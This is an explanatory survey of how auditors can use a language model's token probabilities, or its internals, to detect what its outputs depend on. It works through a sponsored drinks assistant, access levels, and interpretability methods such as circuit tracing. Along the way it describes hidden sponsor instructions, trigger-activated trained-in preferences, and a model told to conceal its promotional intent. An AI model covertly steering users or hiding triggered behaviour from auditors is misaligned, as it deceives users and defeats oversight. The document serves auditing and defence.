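# Whether a language model's step-by-step output probabilities reveal what it depends on

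## How a language model's output breaks down into steps

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. At each step, the network takes in the prefix, which is every token so far, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own output. From the prefix it computes the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. One token is then added to the end of the prefix, and the network runs again. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes this loop as the core method of most language models now in use.

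Auditors can work with the probabilities that the loop produces. If they suspect that one line in the prefix is steering an assistant's advice, they can alter the line, run the network on the altered prefix and see whether the probabilities change. Researchers disagree about how much this procedure reveals, partly because the word "depends" is used loosely.

### The chain rule

The probability of a whole text splits exactly into one factor per token:

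P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over sequences. If a model gives "Try" a probability of 0.5 as the opening word, "green" 0.2 after "Try", and "tea" 0.9 after "Try green", then the text "Try green tea" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so most work in this area uses log probabilities.

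Factoring a text's probability from left to right is a convention. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that, for any well-defined distribution, perplexity (a standard score of how improbable a text is per token) is the same whether one factors the distribution forwards, backwards or in a shuffled order. But the order determines what each factor can show. In a left-to-right model, the distribution at each step reflects the tokens before that step and none after it.

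Every production model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Baptista and colleagues give 4,096 tokens for a version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, and up to 128,000 for later Llama models. Once a text exceeds the window, the oldest tokens drop out and can affect the next-token distribution only through later text that they helped to shape.

### What belongs to the model and what to the sampler

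The network's raw output is a list of logits, one real number per token. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Take an assistant that has just written "I recommend" in reply to a question about hot drinks, and suppose for simplicity that only two tokens are possible. If "tea" has a logit of 2.405 and "coffee" a logit of 2.000, softmax gives tea 0.6 and coffee 0.4. Adding 10 to both logits would change nothing. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts it, logits are log probabilities up to a constant that all tokens share, so an auditor should compare differences between logits and be wary of reading anything into their absolute size. (The blog post *What does a language model model?* speculates that the absolute size may still carry some trace of how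 likely the prefix was, but leaves the question open.)

The network outputs a distribution. Separate software, the sampler, may transform that distribution before drawing a token from it. The most common transformation is temperature, which divides every logit by a number T before softmax. At T = 0.5, the assistant's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches zero, the sampler picks tea every time, which is called greedy decoding. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The user or operator chooses all of these settings; they are not learned in training. Aboulalaâ stresses that only plain sampling, with T = 1 and no tokens removed, produces text whose frequencies follow the model's own distribution.

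The sampler's influence compounds over steps. *What does a language model model?* notes in a footnote that the network alone defines only a next-token distribution. The loop around it defines the distribution over whole texts, so a different loop would define a different distribution. Two seemingly equivalent ways of applying temperature can likewise give very different results. Suppose "tea" has probability 0.6 and can continue in ten equally likely ways, while "coffee" has probability 0.4 and can continue in one. Squaring the probabilities at each step and rescaling them, which is what T = 0.5 does, raises tea to 0.69. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the eleven complete answers instead lowers tea to 0.18, because each of the ten tea answers has a probability of 0.06 before squaring. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives the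 general formula for this gap. Anyone who counts answers from a deployed service is therefore measuring the model and its sampler together.

### Dependence as a comparison

A next-token distribution depends on a factor if replacing that factor by a stated alternative changes the distribution. Write c for a passage in the prefix, c′ for the alternative and r for the rest of the prefix. The size of the dependence is then

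d( P(· | c, r), P(· | c′, r) )

where d is some measure of distance between distributions and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. If the distance is zero, the step does not depend on the choice between c and c′.

Without a sponsor, the drinks assistant gives tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4. When the operator adds a hidden instruction on behalf of a coffee company, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.7. This example is invented, but it is close to current practice. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which, after a soft nudge from the operator, most of 23 frontier models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated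 Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a catalogue where a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With a persuading model, 61.2% of choices went to sponsored titles, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search placement. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, participants' accuracy in detecting the promotion fell below 10%. Those participants saw only text and had no probabilities to compare.

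Several measures can put a number on the sponsor's influence. All those here use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, no sponsor to sponsor | 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) | 0.19 |
| KL divergence, sponsor to no sponsor | 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) | 0.18 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | square root of the average KL divergence to the midpoint (0.45, 0.55) | 0.21 |
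| Log-likelihood ratio of one "tea" | ln(0.6/0.3) | 0.69 |
| Log-likelihood ratio of one "coffee" | ln(0.4/0.7) | −0.56 |

The log-likelihood ratio of a single observed text is the log of how many times more probable that text is under one hypothesis than under another, here "no sponsor" against "sponsor". A single "tea" doubles the odds that there is no sponsor, and a single "coffee" lowers them. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of these ratios over the tokens that the model would produce under the first hypothesis: 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.19. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, likewise interprets the divergence as the expected gain in log probability from restoring a stretch of earlier context. The divergence therefore measures how fast evidence builds up. If there is no sponsor, an auditor who knows both distributions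 and collects independent answers gains about 0.19 nats per answer, and needs around 16 answers on average to reach odds of twenty to one.

The average holds only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution in question. *Right Reset* (2026), which removes prefixes to find natural breaks in a text, notes that scoring text the model didn't generate also gives a ratio, but this ratio isn't an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence.

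KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, as the table shows, and it can be infinite if one distribution rules out a token that the other allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for these reasons when comparing a prompt that reveals the user's identity with a neutral one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero for equal distributions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Its square root is called the Jensen-Shannon distance.

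A single number doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one earlier word at a time from a model's written reasoning and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence at a later word. A large divergence might reflect changes among tokens the model never wrote, so the paper counts a removal as pivotal only if it also changes the most probable token and that change involves the token the model wrote.

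The opposite error is to look only at the written token. If weaker interference lowered the probability of tea from 0.9 to 0.6, the KL divergence would be 0.23 nats, more than in the main example, yet under greedy decoding the assistant would still recommend tea every time in both conditions. *ProvenAI* (2026) makes the same point about sources that a model consults when answering. Removing a source can change the distributions without changing the greedy answer, although the greedy answer can't change unless the distributions do.

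Each of these figures also depends on the alternative used for comparison. Removing the coffee company's instruction gives a distance of 0.21. Replacing it with an equally pushy instruction from a rival coffee company may well give a distance of zero, even though the original instruction was driving the answer. Replacing it with one from a tea company would probably give a distance above 0.21.

In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics after a request of the form "Please write a poem about a hedgehog", then rescored the same poems under altered prompts. Paraphrasing the request shifted the probability of each written token by 0.010 on average, while a prompt asking the model to rate the poem shifted it by 0.034, more than three times as much. The choice of paraphrase also mattered, since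 with four differently worded requests the average shift reached 0.024 for some pairs. A claim that the model depends on its prompt is therefore incomplete unless it names the alternative prompt. These figures cover only the tokens in the poems and leave out the rest of each distribution, so they cannot be compared with a Jensen-Shannon distance.

### Direct and total effects

An earlier passage can affect a later step directly, when the network reads the passage at that step, or indirectly, by changing the text in between, which the network then reads. The direct effect is the change in one step's distribution when an earlier passage changes and all other tokens stay fixed. The total effect is the change in the outcome when a passage changes and the model regenerates everything after it.

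The drinks assistant shows that an instruction can affect a later step without having a direct effect on it. Suppose the assistant names a shop after it names a drink. It names a certain café with probability 0.9 after "coffee" and 0.1 after "tea", whether or not the sponsor's instruction is there, so the instruction's direct effect on the choice of shop is zero. But the instruction raises the probability of "coffee" from 0.4 to 0.7, which raises the café's overall probability from 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The total effect is 0.24, and all of it passes through the choice of drink.

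To isolate the direct effect of changing a prompt, one has to score the same continuation after both prompts. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) explains that if the model generates freely from each prompt, it produces two different texts, and a difference inside the network could come from either the prompt or the text. Xiang, an independent researcher working with small models, therefore puts the same human-written passage after both prompts, so any remaining difference must come from the prompt.

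*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) uses the chain rule to show that the direct effects at each step of a fixed response add up to the change in the response's log probability. For "coffee" followed by the café, the sponsor adds 0.56 at the first step and nothing at the second. Similarly, the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the prefixes that the first distribution generates. That average covers many paths the model might have taken, but one transcript shows only one of them.

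Some experiments fall between the two definitions. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of working before they answer. The first token of the working correlates with its length. "Okay" tends to open long chains, and "To" short ones. The researchers took chains on school mathematics problems, replaced only the first token, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. In the smallest of three models, replacing an opening typical of long chains with "To" cut the average remaining length from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The reverse swap lengthened short chains from 48 remaining tokens to 510 in that model, but only from 43 to 75 in a larger one. Because the next 199 tokens were fixed, changes in the early text cannot fully explain the first token's effect on length. But the text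 after token 200 could vary, so the lengths reflect both the first token's direct effects and the consequences of those effects.

### What can stay hidden, and from whom

A hidden dependence is a dependence on something that the auditor cannot see or has not thought to vary. The coffee company's influence could stay hidden in four ways:

- The instruction is in the text and nobody notices it. It might be one sentence in a two-hundred-page product catalogue that the auditor has on file.
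- The operator withholds the text. Operators usually place their instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and which users often cannot see. Some services also keep back the model's reasoning.
- The influence lies outside the text altogether. The service might send users in one country to a different version of the model, and two identical prefixes would then give different probabilities.
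- Training has built the preference into the model behind a trigger, an input condition that switches on a behaviour otherwise absent. The assistant favours coffee only when, say, a certain phrase occurs, and no instruction about coffee exists anywhere for an auditor to find.

How much of this an auditor can investigate depends on access, which comes in three levels.

| What the auditor has | What it gives in the drinks example |
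|---|---|
| Sampled text | An estimate from counting. With 100 answers the standard error on tea's 0.6 is about 5 percentage points; getting it down to 1 point takes 2,400 answers. |
| Token probabilities | The 0.6 itself, from a single query. |
| Weights (the network's learned parameters) | The 0.6, every intermediate quantity behind it, and the means to alter the computation and run it again. |

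The literature mostly distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but papers define "grey-box" differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts log probabilities as grey-box access, and so in effect does *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which treats the levels as cumulative. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for an investigator who has the server logs and the system prompt but no weights. One "grey-box" auditor might therefore have the probabilities without the sponsor's instruction, while another has the instruction without the probabilities. In practice many outsiders have neither, since *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access as often limited to sampled text and dependent on the developer's discretion. The positions surveyed in *Audits Need Access, Data, and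 Compute. But How Much?* (2026) differ on whether that is enough for a serious audit.

Three views of what output probabilities can reveal underlie the argument over access. The first is that they expose what a model depends on, because only tokens carry over from one step to the next. The second is that an auditor has to look inside the network to find what the model depends on, because the outputs do not show how the model computed them. The third and most sceptical view is that no test of outputs can rule out a hidden dependence, because it may appear only under a condition that nobody tried.

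## The case that step-by-step distributions show what a model depends on

People who study a model through its outputs treat it as a function that maps a prefix to a distribution over the next token. For example, in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) "view language models simply as probability distributions over sequences of tokens".

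The argument for auditing this way starts from the chain rule. Because the rule is exact, the step-by-step distributions fully determine which texts the model will produce and how often. An auditor who can obtain token probabilities can also rerun any step with an edited prefix. In a plain transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) with fixed weights, the tokens determine everything that passes from one step to the next. Whatever led the drinks assistant to write "coffee" must therefore be in the weights, the prefix or the sampler's random draw.

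On this view, comparing the probability of "tea" with and without the coffee company's instruction is enough to determine whether the step depends on that instruction, and any account of the network's internals would have to be consistent with those two probabilities. Experiments that shorten a long prefix and likelihood tests for hidden prompts rely on the same reasoning.

### Why the attention cache adds nothing to the prefix

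Transformers seem to have a memory beyond the text. In each layer, every token position produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, each layer compares that token with the keys of all positions so far and uses the comparison to take a weighted average of their values. Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so a new token never changes the keys and values of earlier ones. Software for running models therefore stores these keys and values in a "KV cache" instead of recomputing them at every step.

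The cache holds thousands of numbers per token, but the weights and the prefix fix all of them. If C is the cache after t tokens, then C = g(x₁, …, xₜ) for some function g, and

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, C) = P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

An auditor who has the whole prefix can delete the cache, run the prefix again, and get the same distribution, apart from small rounding differences. If a service withholds its system prompt, the cache will reflect that prompt, but the information the auditor is missing is still text.

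The network may well compute things in advance. While it processes "recommend", for example, it could compute values that favour a certain café two sentences later, and the cache would carry them forward. But every run from the same prefix computes the same values. Randomness enters only when the sampler draws a token, and that token appears in the text. A plain transformer therefore cannot make a random choice that stays out of the text and still affects later tokens.

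### A choice the model cannot keep to itself

An example with prime numbers illustrates this limit. If a user asks a model to pick two random primes p and q of a given length and write the list [p, q, pq], the model writes the digits of p, then those of q, and then multiplies two numbers that are already in the prefix. For the list [pq, p, q], a person could pick 53 and 61, remember them, write 3233 and then copy out the two primes. But when the model reaches the first digit of p, it has only the request and "[3233," to go on. No earlier step stored a choice of 53 and 61, so the model has to recover them from the product.

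Factoring is easy with numbers this small. When the primes have many hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to factor their product in a reasonable time, and much of modern cryptography relies on there being no way to do so. Suppose a fast procedure gave the right distribution at every step of [pq, p, q]. Anyone could then write a semiprime (a product of two primes) after the opening bracket and let the procedure continue. Only the two factors can follow under the right distribution, so the procedure would factor any such semiprime. If factoring is hard, no such procedure exists.

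Aiming for an approximately correct distribution doesn't help much. Suppose the procedure factors the i-th of N possible products with probability sᵢ, with these probabilities averaging ε. It might favour the products it factors most reliably, writing the i-th with frequency aᵢ. Its overlap with the right distribution is then the sum of min(aᵢsᵢ, 1/N) over all products. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the overlap is at most √ε. A procedure that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts can match at most 1% of the right distribution.

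The argument covers only choices that involve chance. A model that always answered [3233, 53, 61] from memory would never need to factor anything. Similarly, a fixed preference for coffee can last through a conversation without appearing in the text, because the weights reproduce it at every step.

This is partly reassuring for an auditor of a plain transformer. If two runs from the same prompt diverge, the text contains whatever distinguishes them. Suppose a user asks the drinks assistant to think of a drink and let her guess it. After the assistant writes "I have one in mind", the auditor can run the next steps many times from the same prefix. If the assistant reveals tea in 60% of runs and coffee in 40%, it had not settled on a drink. A model can settle on one by first writing it in a private scratchpad, but the choice then consists of tokens, which the auditor can't see because the service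 withholds them.

However, the text can contain information that nobody can extract. For example, a product of two very large primes determines its factors, but neither the auditor nor the model can find them. We can therefore know that a prefix contains everything that varies between runs without knowing how much work it takes to extract that information.

Both lists in the puzzle also record the same random choice, and the chain rule holds exactly for both. But every factor is easy to compute in one order, while some are infeasible to compute in the other.

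### Predicting one prompt from others

A trained model's outputs on different prefixes are related, so testing one prompt can teach an auditor something about others. This isn't guaranteed, since a function of the prefix could in principle take unrelated values on different prefixes. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged logits in large tables. Each row is a "history", such as a prompt, and each column pairs a "future", a piece of text placed after the history, with a candidate for the next token. The entry is that candidate's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Such a table has rank d if d is the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums.

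The researchers drew up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from Wikipedia and kept the 50 most probable next tokens for each future. They tested two sizes of OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters), small versions of Llama and Gemma, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All the tables had approximately, though not exactly, low rank. Their singular values, which measure how much each further dimension contributes, fell off as a power law with exponents between 0.54 and 0.57. When the exponent is above 0.5, each level of relative error requires only a fixed rank, however large the table grows. An untrained copy of the smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.37, low enough that the necessary rank grows with the table, so the regularity comes from training.

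The same team then used the regularity to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of 40,000 other histories. To generate each token, they ran OLMo-1b on each of those histories followed by the text generated so far, added up the logits with the same weights, and sampled from the result. They generated five 15-token continuations for each of 50 target prompts. In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens of the other histories into nonsense. The table gives the KL divergence from the real model, summed over the 15 tokens.

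| Stand-in for OLMo-1b on the target prompt | Ordinary histories | Nonsense histories |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of other prompts | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| OLMo-1b from an earlier stage of training | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| Weighted sum fitted only to the first next token | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b reading only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |

The best result works out to 0.19 nats per token. That is remarkable for text generated without showing the model the target prompt, but it equals the coffee company's entire effect on the choice of drink in the earlier example, so an approximation this rough could easily miss such an instruction. The researchers also needed the target prompt to find the weights, which they did by querying the model on that prompt with many futures. Golowich and colleagues (2026) expect that another model could supply the weights, since the relations between histories partly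 carry over from model to model, but they did not test this.

A good average fit can also hide a rare exception. Suppose a phrase found in one history in a million makes a model behave quite differently. A random sample of 10,000 histories has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the sample includes it, and the fit is off by 5 nats on every future, the average error rises by only 0.0005 nats. Golowich and colleagues (2025) define approximate low rank by an average error of this kind, weighted towards text the model is likely to produce, because a worst-case definition matches real models less well. Their 2026 proof for the exact case has the same difficulty. Part of a table's rank may come from sequences so rare that no algorithm will find them, and the guarantee does not cover those sequences.

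### Too many prefixes and too many answers

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prefixes, so an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of them. Two queries are enough to answer a question about a named passage in a given transcript. But to answer an open question, such as whether anything makes the assistant favour coffee, an auditor has to generalise from the tested prefixes to the rest. Low rank offers some justification for doing so.

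It is still unclear how well justified this view is. Golowich and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model has exact rank d, an algorithm can learn a close copy of it from a number of queries that grows only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size, the text length and the accuracy required. The 2025 paper extends this to approximate rank, provided the error shrinks quickly as the rank rises. In OLMo2-1b, the model measured, the error shrinks roughly as d to the power −0.1, so a tenfold increase in rank removes only about a fifth of it. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this is slower than its theorem requires.

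The two papers give an auditor a clear reason to ask for probabilities instead of samples. Even a model of rank 2 can encode a "noisy parity", in which one output bit indicates, with occasional errors, whether a secret selection of earlier bits contains an odd number of ones. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can learn such a rule from random samples, but an auditor can learn it efficiently by querying the model's probabilities at chosen prefixes.

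The other objection concerns what an auditor wants to know. Token probabilities give the exact probability of any single text. "Recommends coffee" is an event that covers "I recommend coffee", "Try a flat white" and countless other answers, and its probability is a sum:

P(recommends coffee | prefix) = Σ P(x | prefix), over all answers x that recommend coffee

Nobody can list every possible answer, and each one has a tiny probability. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that a long text sampled from a model almost certainly has a log-perplexity close to the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's distributions at each step. If that average is 1 nat per token, a typical 200-token answer has a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷. A sponsor could double the rate of coffee recommendations while every individual answer stayed about that improbable.

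A given step may not show the shift either. If the assistant opens with "I" half the time and "Try" half the time, with or without the sponsor, the first step's distribution stays the same. The difference appears only where the assistant names a drink, which may be at a different step in each answer.

Auditors can get round this by sampling complete answers and counting, but someone has to decide which answers count as recommending coffee, and rare events require many samples. For a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 event at least once, an auditor needs about 30,000 answers. It takes less computation to sample the openings, read the exact probabilities at the step where the assistant names the drink, and average them. An auditor can also ask for a one-word answer, which reduces the event to one or two tokens. But that request changes the prefix, and the assistant may behave differently when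 it answers at length.

### When the order of the steps matters

Perplexity is the same under every factorisation order because each conditional probability is a ratio of two joint probabilities, and multiplying the ratios along any order cancels everything except the probability of the whole text. In the drinks example, the assistant without a sponsor writes "coffee" with probability 0.4 and then names the café with probability 0.9, which gives 0.36. If it named the café first, it would do so with probability 0.42 and then write "coffee" with probability 0.86, which again gives 0.36.

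The sponsor's effect on each step changes with the order. The table splits the KL divergence from the no-sponsor condition to the sponsor condition into one part for each of the two steps.

| | Drink first | Shop first |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Second step | 0 | 0.07 |
| Whole answer | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The sponsor directly affects the choice of shop only when the model writes the shop first, even though the distribution over complete answers is the same in either order. An auditor can report the effect on the whole answer without mentioning the order, but a claim about where the effect arises holds only for the order in which the model writes.

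Real networks don't match the theorem perfectly. Luo and colleagues trained 27 versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on neuroscience papers with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. Forward and backward models assigned very similar perplexities to the same texts (correlation 0.995), but the forward models did slightly and consistently better, and the gap widened with model size. Scrambled models did much worse. The researchers traced the differences to attention, which in the forward and backward models gave more weight to tokens that were very near or very far away. Because these were separate models, the result shows that some orders are easier to learn than others, not that any one model's probabilities are inconsistent.

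Luo and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for treating "p × q = m" and "m = p × q" as one text in two orders, when they are different strings. The same criticism could apply to the two lists of primes. But a model that wrote [pq, p, q] strictly from right to left would write both primes before the product and would only have to multiply, so the difference in difficulty remains even when the same string is written in reverse.

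A left-to-right model gives conditional probabilities for only one order, and any such set defines a consistent distribution over texts. Masked diffusion models lack this guarantee because they can fill in a text in any order. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes, training hides a random share of the tokens and teaches the network to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that revealing one token at a time would be exact in every order if the network's predictions were perfect. Revealing several at once is only an approximation, because the sampler draws them independently.

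Actual predictions fall short of this ideal. In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) used a diffusion model, LLaDA-2.1-mini, to score 128-token continuations of 1,000 web text passages, each in different orders. The average log probability per token was −3.00 from left to right and −3.49 when the least expected tokens came first. Over 128 tokens, that gap of 0.49 nats per token changes the probability of the text by a factor of about 10²⁷. The model's predictions for different orders therefore cannot all come from one distribution.

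Yao tested a single model and varied the order only within blocks of 32 tokens. The worst order also required knowing the text in advance, so nobody could use it to generate text. When the model revealed its highest-confidence tokens first, it still proceeded mostly from left to right. Even so, such a model has no single probability for a given text. *DUEL* (2026) describes it as a family of distributions, one for each rule for choosing what to reveal next, so an auditor has to report the rule alongside the probability.

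With diffusion language models, it is also less clear which step to examine for a dependence. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, point out that the model arrives at each token gradually, over many rounds of refinement. Their method scores each prompt token's contribution separately for every round and layer, which requires access to the network's internal activations.

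## The case that dependence must be read inside the network

Very different computations can produce the same next-token distribution. Suppose two versions of the drinks assistant both give tea 0.6 and coffee 0.4 after "I recommend". One learned from ordinary text that people who ask about hot drinks slightly prefer tea. The other would have favoured coffee, but a tea company paid for extra training that made it favour tea. Someone who sees only the two distributions can't tell which version produced which. Researchers who favour looking inside the network conclude that two models can't be assumed to depend on the same things just because their outputs match.

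How much this argument proves depends on how widely the outputs agree. If the two assistants agree only on this prefix, an auditor can tell them apart from outside by trying other prefixes, such as a question that names a rival tea brand. If they agree on every prefix the auditor has tried, they may still differ on the rest, and inspecting the internals might reveal where. If they agree on every possible prefix, they depend on exactly the same things, because a dependence is by definition a change in the distribution. Their internal differences would then matter only if someone later altered the weights. That is a practical concern, because further training on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024).

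### From reading activations to testing causes

Casper and colleagues made an early case for internal access. They argue that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers without fixing the reasoning. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor can compare the answers given to self-described conservatives and liberals, but even many matching answers are limited evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output).

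A classifier may recover information from a network's activations that the network never uses. In *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), for instance, the activations at a single token were enough, at some layers, to match GPT-J-6B's predictions for later tokens more than 48% of the time. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object to treating such results as signs of planning, because a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future tokens without needing a plan. They require evidence that an internal representation causes both the later word and the wording that leads up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes places where a coming rhyme can be decoded from places where swapping the activations changes the rhyme.

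Recent arguments for internal access also concern diagnosis. If a model keeps inserting a talking point, the cause might be common to most models, shared by one family, or specific to that model, in which case it may be a hidden objective. These causes call for different remedies, and Wu and Che (2026) argue in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* that "distinguishing them requires looking inside the model".

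### Dividing the logits among the input tokens

The most direct internal method measures how much each token in the prefix contributed to the final logits. Oh and Schuler (2023) do this in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* by tracking each input token's contribution through the network separately.

Once the attention weights are fixed at their values from the original run, each token's contribution can pass through the attention layers on its own. The network also rescales its vectors at every layer, and the method applies the original scaling factor to every contribution. The feedforward layers, which process each position separately, are harder because they aren't linear. There the method replaces the curve with its tangent line at the point where the network was operating. The slope applies to each token's contribution,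 and the intercept goes into a separate bias term. At the end,

logits = contribution of token 1 + … + contribution of token n + bias

The sum exactly equals the original logits. Oh and Schuler score a token by subtracting its contribution from the logits, applying softmax again and recording how far the log probability of the next word falls.

This score can differ from the effect of deleting the token. The drinks assistant gives coffee a probability of 0.7 with the sponsor's line and 0.4 without it. Suppose the decomposition assigns the line 0.8 logits of the gap between coffee and tea. Subtracting that contribution lowers coffee only to 0.51. The rest of the drop comes from the line's influence on how the network attended to and processed other words, which the method holds fixed. The decomposition can therefore divide one run's logits exactly without exactly predicting the output of a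 run where the line is deleted.

Oh and Schuler applied the method to a version of Meta's 2022 model OPT with about 125 million parameters. For each of 162,882 predicted words, they identified the most influential earlier word and used regression to find which factors correlated with its influence. Word association here means how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance.

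| Factor, in the order added | Gain in the regression's log-likelihood | Final coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Association between adjacent words | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| Association within documents | 3,195 | 1.29 |
| Syntactic link between the two words | 1,982 | 1.06 |
| Reference to the same entity | 26 | 0.12 |

The paper concludes that the model relies mainly on word association, as when "wedding" predicts "groom", and less on syntax. The gains support that ordering, but each gain measures only what the earlier factors left unexplained. In the final regression, the coefficient for syntax is nearly as large as those for association. The result for shared reference is much clearer. When the model predicted a personal pronoun, the most influential word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person only 27% of the time, compared with 37% for choosing the most recent pronoun. For singular proper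 nouns the figure was 61%, but 69% of those names repeated an earlier mention word for word, so the model may often be copying a name rather than tracking a person through the text.

The bias term belongs to no token, so an auditor can't assign its part of the logits to anything in the prefix. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the network attended to one word and not another. The regression covers only one small model and English text.

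### Tracing a rhyme to the line break

Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, looks for the intermediate steps between the input and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feedforward layers. It has 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
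2. For one prompt, put the transcoder in place of those layers. Keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add an error term wherever the substitute's activations differ from the model's.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. Remove the weak connections and group related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph.
4. Return to the original model, suppress or inject groups of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

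When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". An outside auditor could replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" and get "Sacramento", but the model would give that answer whether it worked out the state first or had memorised pairs of cities. The graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers kept the prompt the same and replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". That supports the two-step path, although the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

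Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't have settled what it depended on. The model correctly added 36 and 59, then explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph showed one path that estimated the sum and another that found its last digit.

In the best-known case, the model rhymed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it. Rewriting the first line to end in another sound would change the last word in either case, so this test can't distinguish between the two.

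Lindsey and colleagues found that the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features contributed to the final word and also to the earlier word "like", through features that usually precede comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In another test, they suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

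The preceding text determines the "rabbit" features, so they are not a memory separate from it. But the output probabilities at the line break cover only the next token, so they need not reflect those features. Sampling many complete lines would show that "rabbit" is a likely ending, but not when the model selected it.

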